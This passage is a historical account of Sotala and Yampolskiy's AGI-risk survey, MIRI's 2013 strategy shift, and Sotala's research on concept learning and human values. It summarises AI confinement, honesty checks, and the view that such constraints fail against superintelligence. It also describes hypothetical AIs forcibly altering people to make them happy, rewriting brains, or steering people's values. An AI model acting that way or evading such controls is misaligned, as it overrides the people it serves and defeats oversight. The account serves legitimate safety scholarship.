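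Sotala and Yampolskiy were more favorable to regulation, though they didn't know which kind would work. Yampolskiy had suggested review boards for AGI research like those that oversee medical studies, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban. Grant Wilson, a legal scholar, had proposed a treaty under which states would regulate or suspend research once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern". Such rules have to work everywhere, because a country that held back might lose a large military and economic advantage to one that didn't. Nobody had yet found a clear line between ordinary AI and AGI. Mass surveillance could help with enforcement, but it is ethically troubling and politically unpopular. Despite these problems, Sotala and Yampolskiy generally supported regulation because they considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes and countries had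 managed to regulate other technologies.

Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider giving up AGI viable. The environmentalist Bill McKibben had cited China's renunciation of seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's of firearms in the 1600s as precedents. They noted that neither renunciation lasted, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. They knew of no general-purpose technology like AGI that people had abandoned for good. Anthony Berglas, who had proposed destroying powerful processors and banning new ones, told them he no longer believed this could work.

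The last societal option was to enhance people so that they could keep up with AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy preferred uploading to other forms of enhancement because software is easier to study and upgrade than a living brain. A research team that uploaded itself early could run much faster than everyone else and gain extra time to solve the safety problem, although it would need to be extremely trustworthy. But AGI might arrive before uploading did, and competition among uploads might favour those who cared little about being deleted or about much of what people now enjoy. They also cited Sotala's work with Valpola on merging minds as a reason for caution. They concluded that uploading might buy time but probably would not be enough.

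### Constraints from outside

Other proposals restrict what the AGI can do rather than changing its goals. The best known is confinement, in which developers run the AGI in a closed environment and limit its contact with the world. Yampolskiy had proposed letting people ask it only "safe questions", which a person could eventually answer without help. For example, a researcher with two possible cancer treatments might ask which to test first. The answer would save her time, but in principle she could have found the better treatment without it. Another suggestion was to include questions with known answers to check whether the AGI was being honest.

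Sotala and Yampolskiy reported a near-consensus that such constraints might buy time with less advanced AGIs but would be useless against superintelligent ones. Constraints also make an AGI less useful, so some developers would choose not to use them. Sotala and Yampolskiy still wanted researchers to write cheap, ready-made confinement software, because a team that built an AGI unexpectedly might not have spent much on security and would be more likely to take precautions that cost almost nothing. They recommended this cautiously, since a team with basic software might decide that it had done its duty.

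Other writers proposed that AGIs police one another, so that people would not have to guard something more intelligent than themselves. But this works only if most of the AGIs are already safe, so Sotala and Yampolskiy did not count it as an independent solution.

### Designs meant to be safe from within

An "Oracle AI" would only answer questions. Karnofsky had suggested a version that was "just a calculator", with no goals of its own, which would leave decisions to people. Sotala and Yampolskiy mainly doubted that people would keep making those decisions. Trading programs already acted within fractions of a second, too fast for anybody to approve each trade, and the US military planned to have operators supervise robots' attacks rather than authorise them. People might also stop checking the advice. Some researchers worried that doctors would come to automatically follow APACHE, a medical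 expert system, and that its recommendations would become hard to challenge. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered an Oracle AI a useful stepping stone but not a solution in itself.

For AGIs that act freely, one approach is to program in an ethical theory. Sotala and Yampolskiy dismissed Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as too vague to implement and often contradictory once made precise. They preferred value learning, where the AGI learns what people want instead of starting with a fixed list. In Daniel Dewey's version, the AGI begins with many possible descriptions of human preferences and a probability for each. For example, it might assign an 80% probability to a patient caring most about living longer and 20% to her caring most about comfort. It would use both possibilities to compare treatments, and update the probabilities as it learned more about her.

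People's preferences do not fit such descriptions well, because they change over time and contradict each other. People also have desires about their desires, as when an addict wants a drug but wishes he didn't. Yudkowsky's answer was "coherent extrapolated volition", which would have an AGI act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that this might take an enormous amount of computing, and that the AGI would have to behave safely before the computation was finished. There may also be several valid ways to extrapolate values and no objective reason to choose one. They still ranked value learning among the most important work to do, because no other design that starts from an ethical theory seemed to account for the complexity of values.

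They were much more sceptical of designs that let good behaviour develop through training. A reinforcement-learning AGI learns to do whatever earns it rewards, so rewarding it for ethical choices is safe only as long as people control the rewards. Bill Hibbard had once proposed training AGIs to make people happy, but he withdrew the idea because such an AGI might forcibly alter people to make them happier. AGIs with human-like minds seemed more promising, since they might learn values as people do. But nobody knew how human-like they had to be, and people have a long record of abusing power.

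Two further kinds of work could support the other designs. "Motivational weaknesses" would make an AGI easier to control, for instance by giving it goals it could satisfy with few resources. Under formal verification, an AGI would prove that a change to its code preserved its goals before making the change. Sotala and Yampolskiy called this the only way to be highly confident that a system is safe, though they admitted that it might be impossible. Attackers had broken communication protocols that cryptographers had proved secure, because the proofs rested on assumptions that did not hold in practice.

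### The proposals they preferred

For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses. These could help a careful team build a safer AGI but would not stop a careless team elsewhere. Regulation and human enhancement might reduce the risk somewhat. For the long term, they thought value learning would be the most reliable approach if anyone could make it work. Human-like designs were their second choice, less reliable but possibly easier to build, and formal verification would help with either. Their main recommendation for society was to fund more research into safe AGI.

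This ranking depends more on their premises than on any test of the proposals, since nobody had an AGI to test them on. A reader who expected slower progress and more robust values could accept most of their descriptions of the proposals and still rank law and gradual integration first.

### Reception and later developments

Little public criticism of the survey survives. One Less Wrong reader complained that MIRI's papers were consistently too long for journals. Another thought it pointless to discuss regulation without broad monitoring, because researchers would build whatever they liked. The survey addresses that objection in its pages on surveillance, where Sotala and Yampolskiy also suggest that secret AGI projects might need investments large enough to notice. They got more useful feedback in private. They thank more than 40 people by name, including Hanson, Hibbard and others whose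 proposals they criticised, which gives some reason to trust their descriptions of those proposals.

In July 2013, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who organised the Academy meeting, called the survey sober and very well researched. He said it should be required reading for AI researchers who gave no thought to the consequences of a breakthrough. Häggström followed Sotala's and Yampolskiy's later work, and in *An essential collection on AI safety and security* (2018) he picked out Sotala's chapter on the different routes to an AI catastrophe as one of the most interesting in a book that Yampolskiy edited. Sotala and Yampolskiy also co-wrote, with many others, a 2019 paper on the long-term future of civilisation.

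The survey soon became dated as a guide to the literature. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) set out to provide an up-to-date collection of references in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, and they thanked Sotala for his comments. In a shorter version, they called the earlier survey extensive but said the field had grown significantly since.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also could not foresee which kind of AI would dominate. They discussed neural networks only briefly, as one way to build a human-like AGI. Companies now build their leading systems from large neural networks and commonly train them on people's ratings of their answers. This training combines two approaches that the survey treats separately, because the system learns people's preferences and is rewarded for matching them. The survey's objection to reinforcement learning still applies, since the method depends on people's ability to judge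 the answers and control the rewards.

Sotala and Yampolskiy expected little regulation soon, because most academics did not consider AGI a serious threat. In 2024, the European Union nevertheless adopted its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

MIRI later moved towards the option that Sotala and Yampolskiy had rejected most firmly. According to an account quoted in a comment under *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had come to believe that humanity should not try to solve the technical problem at its current level of ability. They preferred that the world prevent powerful AGIs for long enough to enhance human intelligence, perhaps through uploading, and then leave the problem to the resulting smarter people.

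## MIRI's turn to mathematics and Sotala's work on human values, 2013 to 2016

In April, three months before the survey came out as a technical report, MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less research of that kind and more on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It would also put less effort into public outreach. Its staff had spent dozens of hours on planning between January and March, with input from more than 20 outside advisors.

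The institute had already given up two of its three main activities, leaving only research. Its rationality training had moved to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Singularity University had acquired the Singularity Summit. Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that MIRI had provisionally agreed in mid-2012 to cut outreach if the Summit deal went through. In April, MIRI decided which research to do.

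### Why MIRI chose mathematics

MIRI distinguished between explaining what insiders already knew, studying strategy, and working out how to build a Friendly AI. Within Friendly AI work, it separated problems that a mathematician could start on immediately from problems still too confusing to state clearly. Its example of a confusing problem was how to extrapolate human values, which is close to what Sotala later worked on.

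MIRI chose mathematics over strategy research partly because few people knew enough to do strategy research well. Newcomers could not easily catch up, since insiders had never clearly written up most of their analysis. The work was also speculative, crossed several disciplines and depended on assumptions that many academics did not share. A mathematician, however, could enjoy a clearly stated problem without caring about AI risk. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it. MIRI planned to test the approach through small workshops costing about $5,000 each before hiring many mathematicians.

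In October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed the strategy with Karnofsky and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic). In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky gave the simpler case that MIRI should deal with the problem because civilisation was not doing so. He had little hope of handing safety results to some careless AGI project 30 years later, and wanted to gather people who would do the research themselves.

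Muehlhauser had changed his mind about strategy research at the beginning of 2013, for several reasons. He thought that technical work more easily attracted "higher-g thinkers" (people with higher general intelligence). He wanted those people to think about strategy too, and was recruiting workshop participants for a reading group on a draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Technical work also won more attention from academics. He expected that only people who tried to build a safe system could answer some strategic questions, such as how many disastrous designs lie close to a good one. Other groups, including the Future of Humanity Institute, had also taken up much of the work that used to occupy MIRI.

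Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Amodei asked about vision systems that learn by statistical methods and that nobody fully understands. He doubted that an AI containing one would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky was fairly unworried about such a component as long as it only described the world and did not decide how the AI should act or change itself. He was much more pessimistic about adding safety to a complete system built without it. Muehlhauser's claim about talent is hard to assess because he gave no figures, but the response from Gowers and several other mathematicians gave some support to his claim about academic attention.

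In explaining the new plan, MIRI said that more expository work might not be worth much, partly because of Bostrom's book and Sotala's forthcoming survey with Yampolskiy. The survey was Sotala's largest project for the institute.

Muehlhauser reached a similar conclusion in MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014). He listed the survey among four papers that MIRI had self-published, and Sotala's "A brief history of ethically concerned scientists" among nine in-depth blog posts. Sotala's post had drawn about 4,500 page views, compared with 15,500 for the most popular piece. A post of this length took 10 to 60 hours, whereas an interview with an expert took only a few. Muehlhauser also thought that new strategy research taught MIRI little for the effort. He wrote that it might take ten doctoral theses to find enough evidence to double the odds on one important question.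 He concluded that MIRI should stop doing large strategy projects itself and should explain existing ideas and describe open questions for others.

The change lasted. According to another part of *2013 in Review*, MIRI produced about as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all earlier years combined. Muehlhauser wrote in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) that MIRI would finish a few pending strategy projects and then leave most such work to other organisations.

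### Sotala's departure from the staff

Sotala left the staff between September 2012, when the institute hired him, and July 2013, when the announcement of his survey with Yampolskiy described him as a "past MIRI researcher". The following year, MIRI wrote that he had contributed to the article on famous AI predictions "during his time as a MIRI researcher". Neither he nor MIRI seems to have publicly explained why he left, and no source links his departure to the change of strategy.

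MIRI did link someone else's departure to its move towards research. On 18 April 2013 it announced that Ioven Fables, an executive assistant, was leaving because the move had changed its operational needs, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Muehlhauser mentioned Fables but not Sotala in the operations part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013), but the omission means little because he was writing about operations staff.

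The timing fits the new strategy, because MIRI now had less use for a researcher who wrote long surveys, but it fits other explanations equally well. The job may have ended with the survey, or Sotala may have wanted to finish his degree. His 2015 master's thesis was about Bayes Academy, a game he designed to teach Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another.

### Teaching an AI human concepts

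Sotala returned to AI safety with "Concept learning for safe autonomous AI" (2015), a paper for a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas. He announced it on Less Wrong in *My new paper*, saying he hoped it would start a new subfield of Friendly AI research. He thanked Steve Rayhawk, who had helped run the visiting fellows program, and said he probably wouldn't have finished the paper without Rayhawk's feedback.

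An AI that acts on its own may have to respect things like well-being and rights, which nobody can define rigorously, though people manage without definitions. Sotala reviewed evidence that the human brain generates its concepts with a fairly limited set of rules and mechanisms. If so, developers might not have to define well-being for an AI. They could build one that forms concepts much as people do, and it might arrive at similar ones.

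Sotala developed the idea in an April 2015 post, *Concept Safety*, which offered some of the evidence for it. People who can both see and touch an object combine the two senses almost as Bayesian statistics prescribes, which suggests that the brain has found a nearly optimal method that a machine might also find. A commenter, Jacob Cannell, added an example from vision. An early stage of the visual cortex breaks images down into simple striped patterns, and most machine vision systems learn similar patterns in their first stage when trained on natural images. These examples support Sotala's hypothesis for perception, but they are weaker evidence for abstract concepts such as rights.

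Sotala listed several complications:

- Human thought depends on having a body, which an AI might lack.
- Evolution may have left vestiges in human thinking that an AI would have no reason to share.
- Concepts are partly social, so a machine that learned alone might miss some of their content.
- Developers would need some way to compare an AI's internal representations with people's.

For the last of these, he suggested in 2015 that researchers could train a program to recognise concepts in recordings of a person's brain activity. They could then train the AI so that the same program also recognised those concepts inside the AI.

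Readers on Less Wrong mostly liked the paper, and their objections were about how Sotala had framed it. One found the opening of the abstract contradictory, because it said that an AI might need concepts that "cannot be rigorously defined" and then that people needed to specify them accurately. Another reader defended him by saying that you can teach somebody about the moon by describing it precisely or by pointing at it. Sotala agreed with this reading and rewrote the passage. He had meant a definition to be a list of necessary and sufficient conditions, and specifying a concept to be something broader, such as building a system that could learn it. Another commenter objected to the word "complications" because the draft treated embodiment, evolution and social life as core problems, and Sotala agreed to change it.

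In the April discussion, Cannell argued that similar concepts were almost guaranteed, because any given learning task has an optimal solution and good learners will all approach it. Sotala replied that this also assumes that the best way to organise information is the same for brain cells and digital computers, and that the brain is close to that optimum. He thought the first assumption was probably false if taken literally, although developers could choose a design that was slightly worse for a computer and more like a brain. He thought the second probably held for old abilities such as combining the senses, but not for recent ones such as abstract mathematics. Cannell answered that the cortex seems to learn everything with the same general method. Sotala accepted that there was good evidence for this, but he expected evolution to have tuned the method to the tasks our ancestors faced, especially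 dealing with other people. His more cautious position matters for safety because moral concepts are largely about other people.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on large-scale risks from technology, supported the next stage with a $20,000 grant. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, Sotala would review the literature and run experiments to see whether deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could produce "moral concepts", the concepts through which people define their moral values. He would also investigate how rewards shape people's concepts and values, and this part of the project led to his 2016 paper. His list of publications contains no experimental paper from the project.

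### What human values are

By February 2016 Sotala was a MIRI research associate, an unsalaried outside researcher, and in that role he presented a second workshop paper, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala 2016). He pointed out that people had proposed several ways for an AI to learn human values without satisfactorily defining what the AI was supposed to learn.

The nearest thing to a definition of human values came from economics and decision theory. In these fields, a preference is in effect a function that takes the state of a person and of the world and gives the person's choice between options. If the choices are consistent enough, a single utility function can represent them. The theory is easy to use because economists don't need to know why people prefer what they do. People's choices are known to be inconsistent, but Sotala thought this was far from the theory's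 worst problem.

He was more concerned that the theory treats a preference as a black box. It can't represent a person in conflict with himself, or the difference between wanting something and enjoying it, which depend on distinct processes in the brain. It also can't predict how values will change or how they apply to something new. For example, American law once held that a landowner owned the air above his land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Landowners lost little by the change, and it made air travel possible. An AI given only people's preference for unlimited ownership, without the reasons for it, could not have worked out that they would accept the change.

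Sotala's alternative starts from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns to collect rewards in an uncertain environment. Evolution favours animals that leave more descendants, but no animal can observe its own lifetime success and use it to guide its behaviour. Sotala borrowed a formal model of this from Satinder Singh and colleagues. In the model, an agent has a reward function and lives in one of a range of possible environments. Its evolutionary fitness is calculated from its life history. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness across the environments. The agent pursues reward and never observes its fitness. On this model, people would be expected to find rewarding whatever tended to help their ancestors leave descendants.

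The best reward function can reward behaviour that has no immediate use. In one simulation, agents could not raise their fitness during the first half of their lives, but the best reward function still rewarded them for practising simple skills that they would need later. Children and young animals may enjoy play for the same reason.

In this theory, reward differs from value, which is the total reward that an agent can expect from a situation onward, given how it will behave. If eating a bun gives 10 units of reward and nine in ten visits to a bakery end with a bun, standing at the bakery door has a value of 9, although nothing rewarding has happened yet. An agent needs to group situations of similar value, and Sotala argued that concepts do this. He cited a DeepMind AI that learned to play 49 Atari games. When it played *Space Invaders*, it represented two screens similarly if they were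 about equally promising, even if they looked different, and represented similar-looking screens differently if one was much better.

Sotala proposed that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, so that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. The brain stores at least part of this information as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a thought. For example, someone who came to love a bakery for its buns might still love it after it stopped selling them.

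Affect behaves as this theory predicts. It depends on the state of the body. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but rats short of salt start to want it even before they have tasted it in that condition. Affect also spreads backwards from an event to whatever leads to it. A person who avoids zoos for fear of snakes may become anxious about any situation where someone might invite them to one, much as a learning agent passes the value of one state to the states before it. Sotala found a similar pattern in morality, where the psychologist Jonathan Haidt had argued that people usually feel a quick approval or disapproval and find the reasons afterwards. This evidence makes the theory plausible, but it does not show that affect is how the brain stores value.

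### One choice under two definitions

The two definitions give different results in an experiment that Sotala cites. A researcher shows a child one tray with five treats and another with two, and explains that the child will get the tray they *don't* point at. Many three-year-olds understand the rule and still point at the five treats, so they get two.

If a preference is whatever leads to the choice, these children prefer two treats to five, and an AI that learned values only from their choices would give them fewer treats. Under Sotala's definition, the AI would look at how the children feel about the outcomes. They find the thought of five treats more attractive than the thought of two, which is probably why they point at the wrong tray. The AI would conclude that they value having more treats and are bad at this game. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Sotala's work, makes the same point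 about a student torn over whether to study for an exam, whose decision may depend on a complex mental process rather than a comparison of two numbers.

The children surely did simply make a mistake, as an economist could reply. But calling it a mistake requires evidence of what they want other than what they chose, and the definition doesn't provide any.

Sotala also sketched how an AI could use his definition. It would first learn what a person finds rewarding, then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible futures. If a future was unfamiliar, the AI would predict how rewarding the person would find life in it. The AI would judge its own actions in the same way, by the person's present values, to keep it from rewriting people's brains to make them easy to please. This safeguard works only if the AI has already learned those values fairly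 accurately.

Sotala also made a more troubling suggestion about people whose values conflict. He thought there might be several reasonable ways to resolve such a conflict, and that the AI could nudge a person towards the values that were easiest to satisfy, if the person's existing values allowed it. He was optimistic that AIs could guide whole populations towards values that most people could agree on. But an AI that can choose what people will want has a great deal of power over them, and their consent is a weak check if the AI also influences what they consent to.

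At an anonymous reviewer's request, Sotala added an evaluation of the theory, in which he acknowledged its limits. The theory was not specific enough to make new predictions. It did not fully explain why people act against their own deeper wishes, so it was better at describing what the children with the treats valued than at explaining their failure. It also left out theories of slower, less emotional moral reasoning, which correctly predict that less emotional people make more utilitarian judgements. He called his decision to focus on what people like, rather than what they want, a "preliminary conjecture".

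### How this differed from MIRI's own agenda

MIRI's technical research had gone in another direction. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) chose problems that few others were studying and that researchers could make progress on immediately. The problems also had to matter specifically for safe AI and be ones that people could not safely leave to an AI.

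A typical example concerns an AI that designs a smarter successor. The AI can't simply argue that its own reasoning is sound, that its successor reasons in a similar way, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too, because results in mathematical logic show that a formal system that reasons like this about itself becomes inconsistent. MIRI's researchers wanted to find out how an AI could trust its successor without this inconsistency, a precise question that has nothing to do with human psychology.

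Soares and Fallenstein considered value learning vital and gave it a section of the agenda. They imagined training an AI on many examples of happy people, labelled good, and suffering people, labelled bad. The AI might conclude that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and build large numbers of simple animatronic figures. They proposed an AI that would notice what its examples left unclear and ask its operators. Sotala's AI would instead predict how a person would feel about living among the figures. That prediction would be reassuring only if the person in it knew the figures were machines.

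The two approaches overlapped on one problem. Soares and Fallenstein asked how an AI told to produce diamonds could find "diamond" in its own model of the world, which might describe physics quite differently from how the people who gave it the goal would. Sotala's work on concepts might have made this easier, since an AI that divided the world into concepts as people do would have less to translate.

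Sotala differed more from Soares and Fallenstein on what to leave to machines. He thought an AI could plausibly discover each person's sources of reward by itself, once researchers had suitably defined what it was looking for. Soares and Fallenstein warned against delegating a crucial task before people had a solid theory of it. Sotala's definition was a first attempt at such a theory, but by his own account it was not yet precise enough to test.

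Sotala knew of only one comparable proposal, Eren Sezener's, in which an AI would search through all possible programs for the reward function that best explained a person's behaviour, favouring simpler programs. Sotala thought that simplicity alone might not narrow the search enough. His subject was much less tractable than MIRI's mathematics, because he needed to combine several unfinished sciences before he could make a prediction, whereas a mathematician can check a proof. MIRI's choice to focus on mathematics made sense for an institute that wanted results other researchers could build on quickly, but it left the question of what human values are mainly to people outside its core staff.

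### After MIRI

By September 2016, Kumar listed Sotala as a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, although Sotala's contact address was still at MIRI. In 2017, he and Lukas Gloor published a paper on whether superintelligence would cause or prevent such suffering. He kept writing about values in online essays, including one on a "two-layer model of human values" that he posted to the Alignment Forum.

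On his Less Wrong profile, which shows posts from July and August 2026, Sotala writes that he used to do research for MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk (formerly the Foundational Research Institute). He writes that he now makes his living as an emotion coach and Substack writer. MIRI changed course again in 2023, when it began to prioritize policy and public communication over research.
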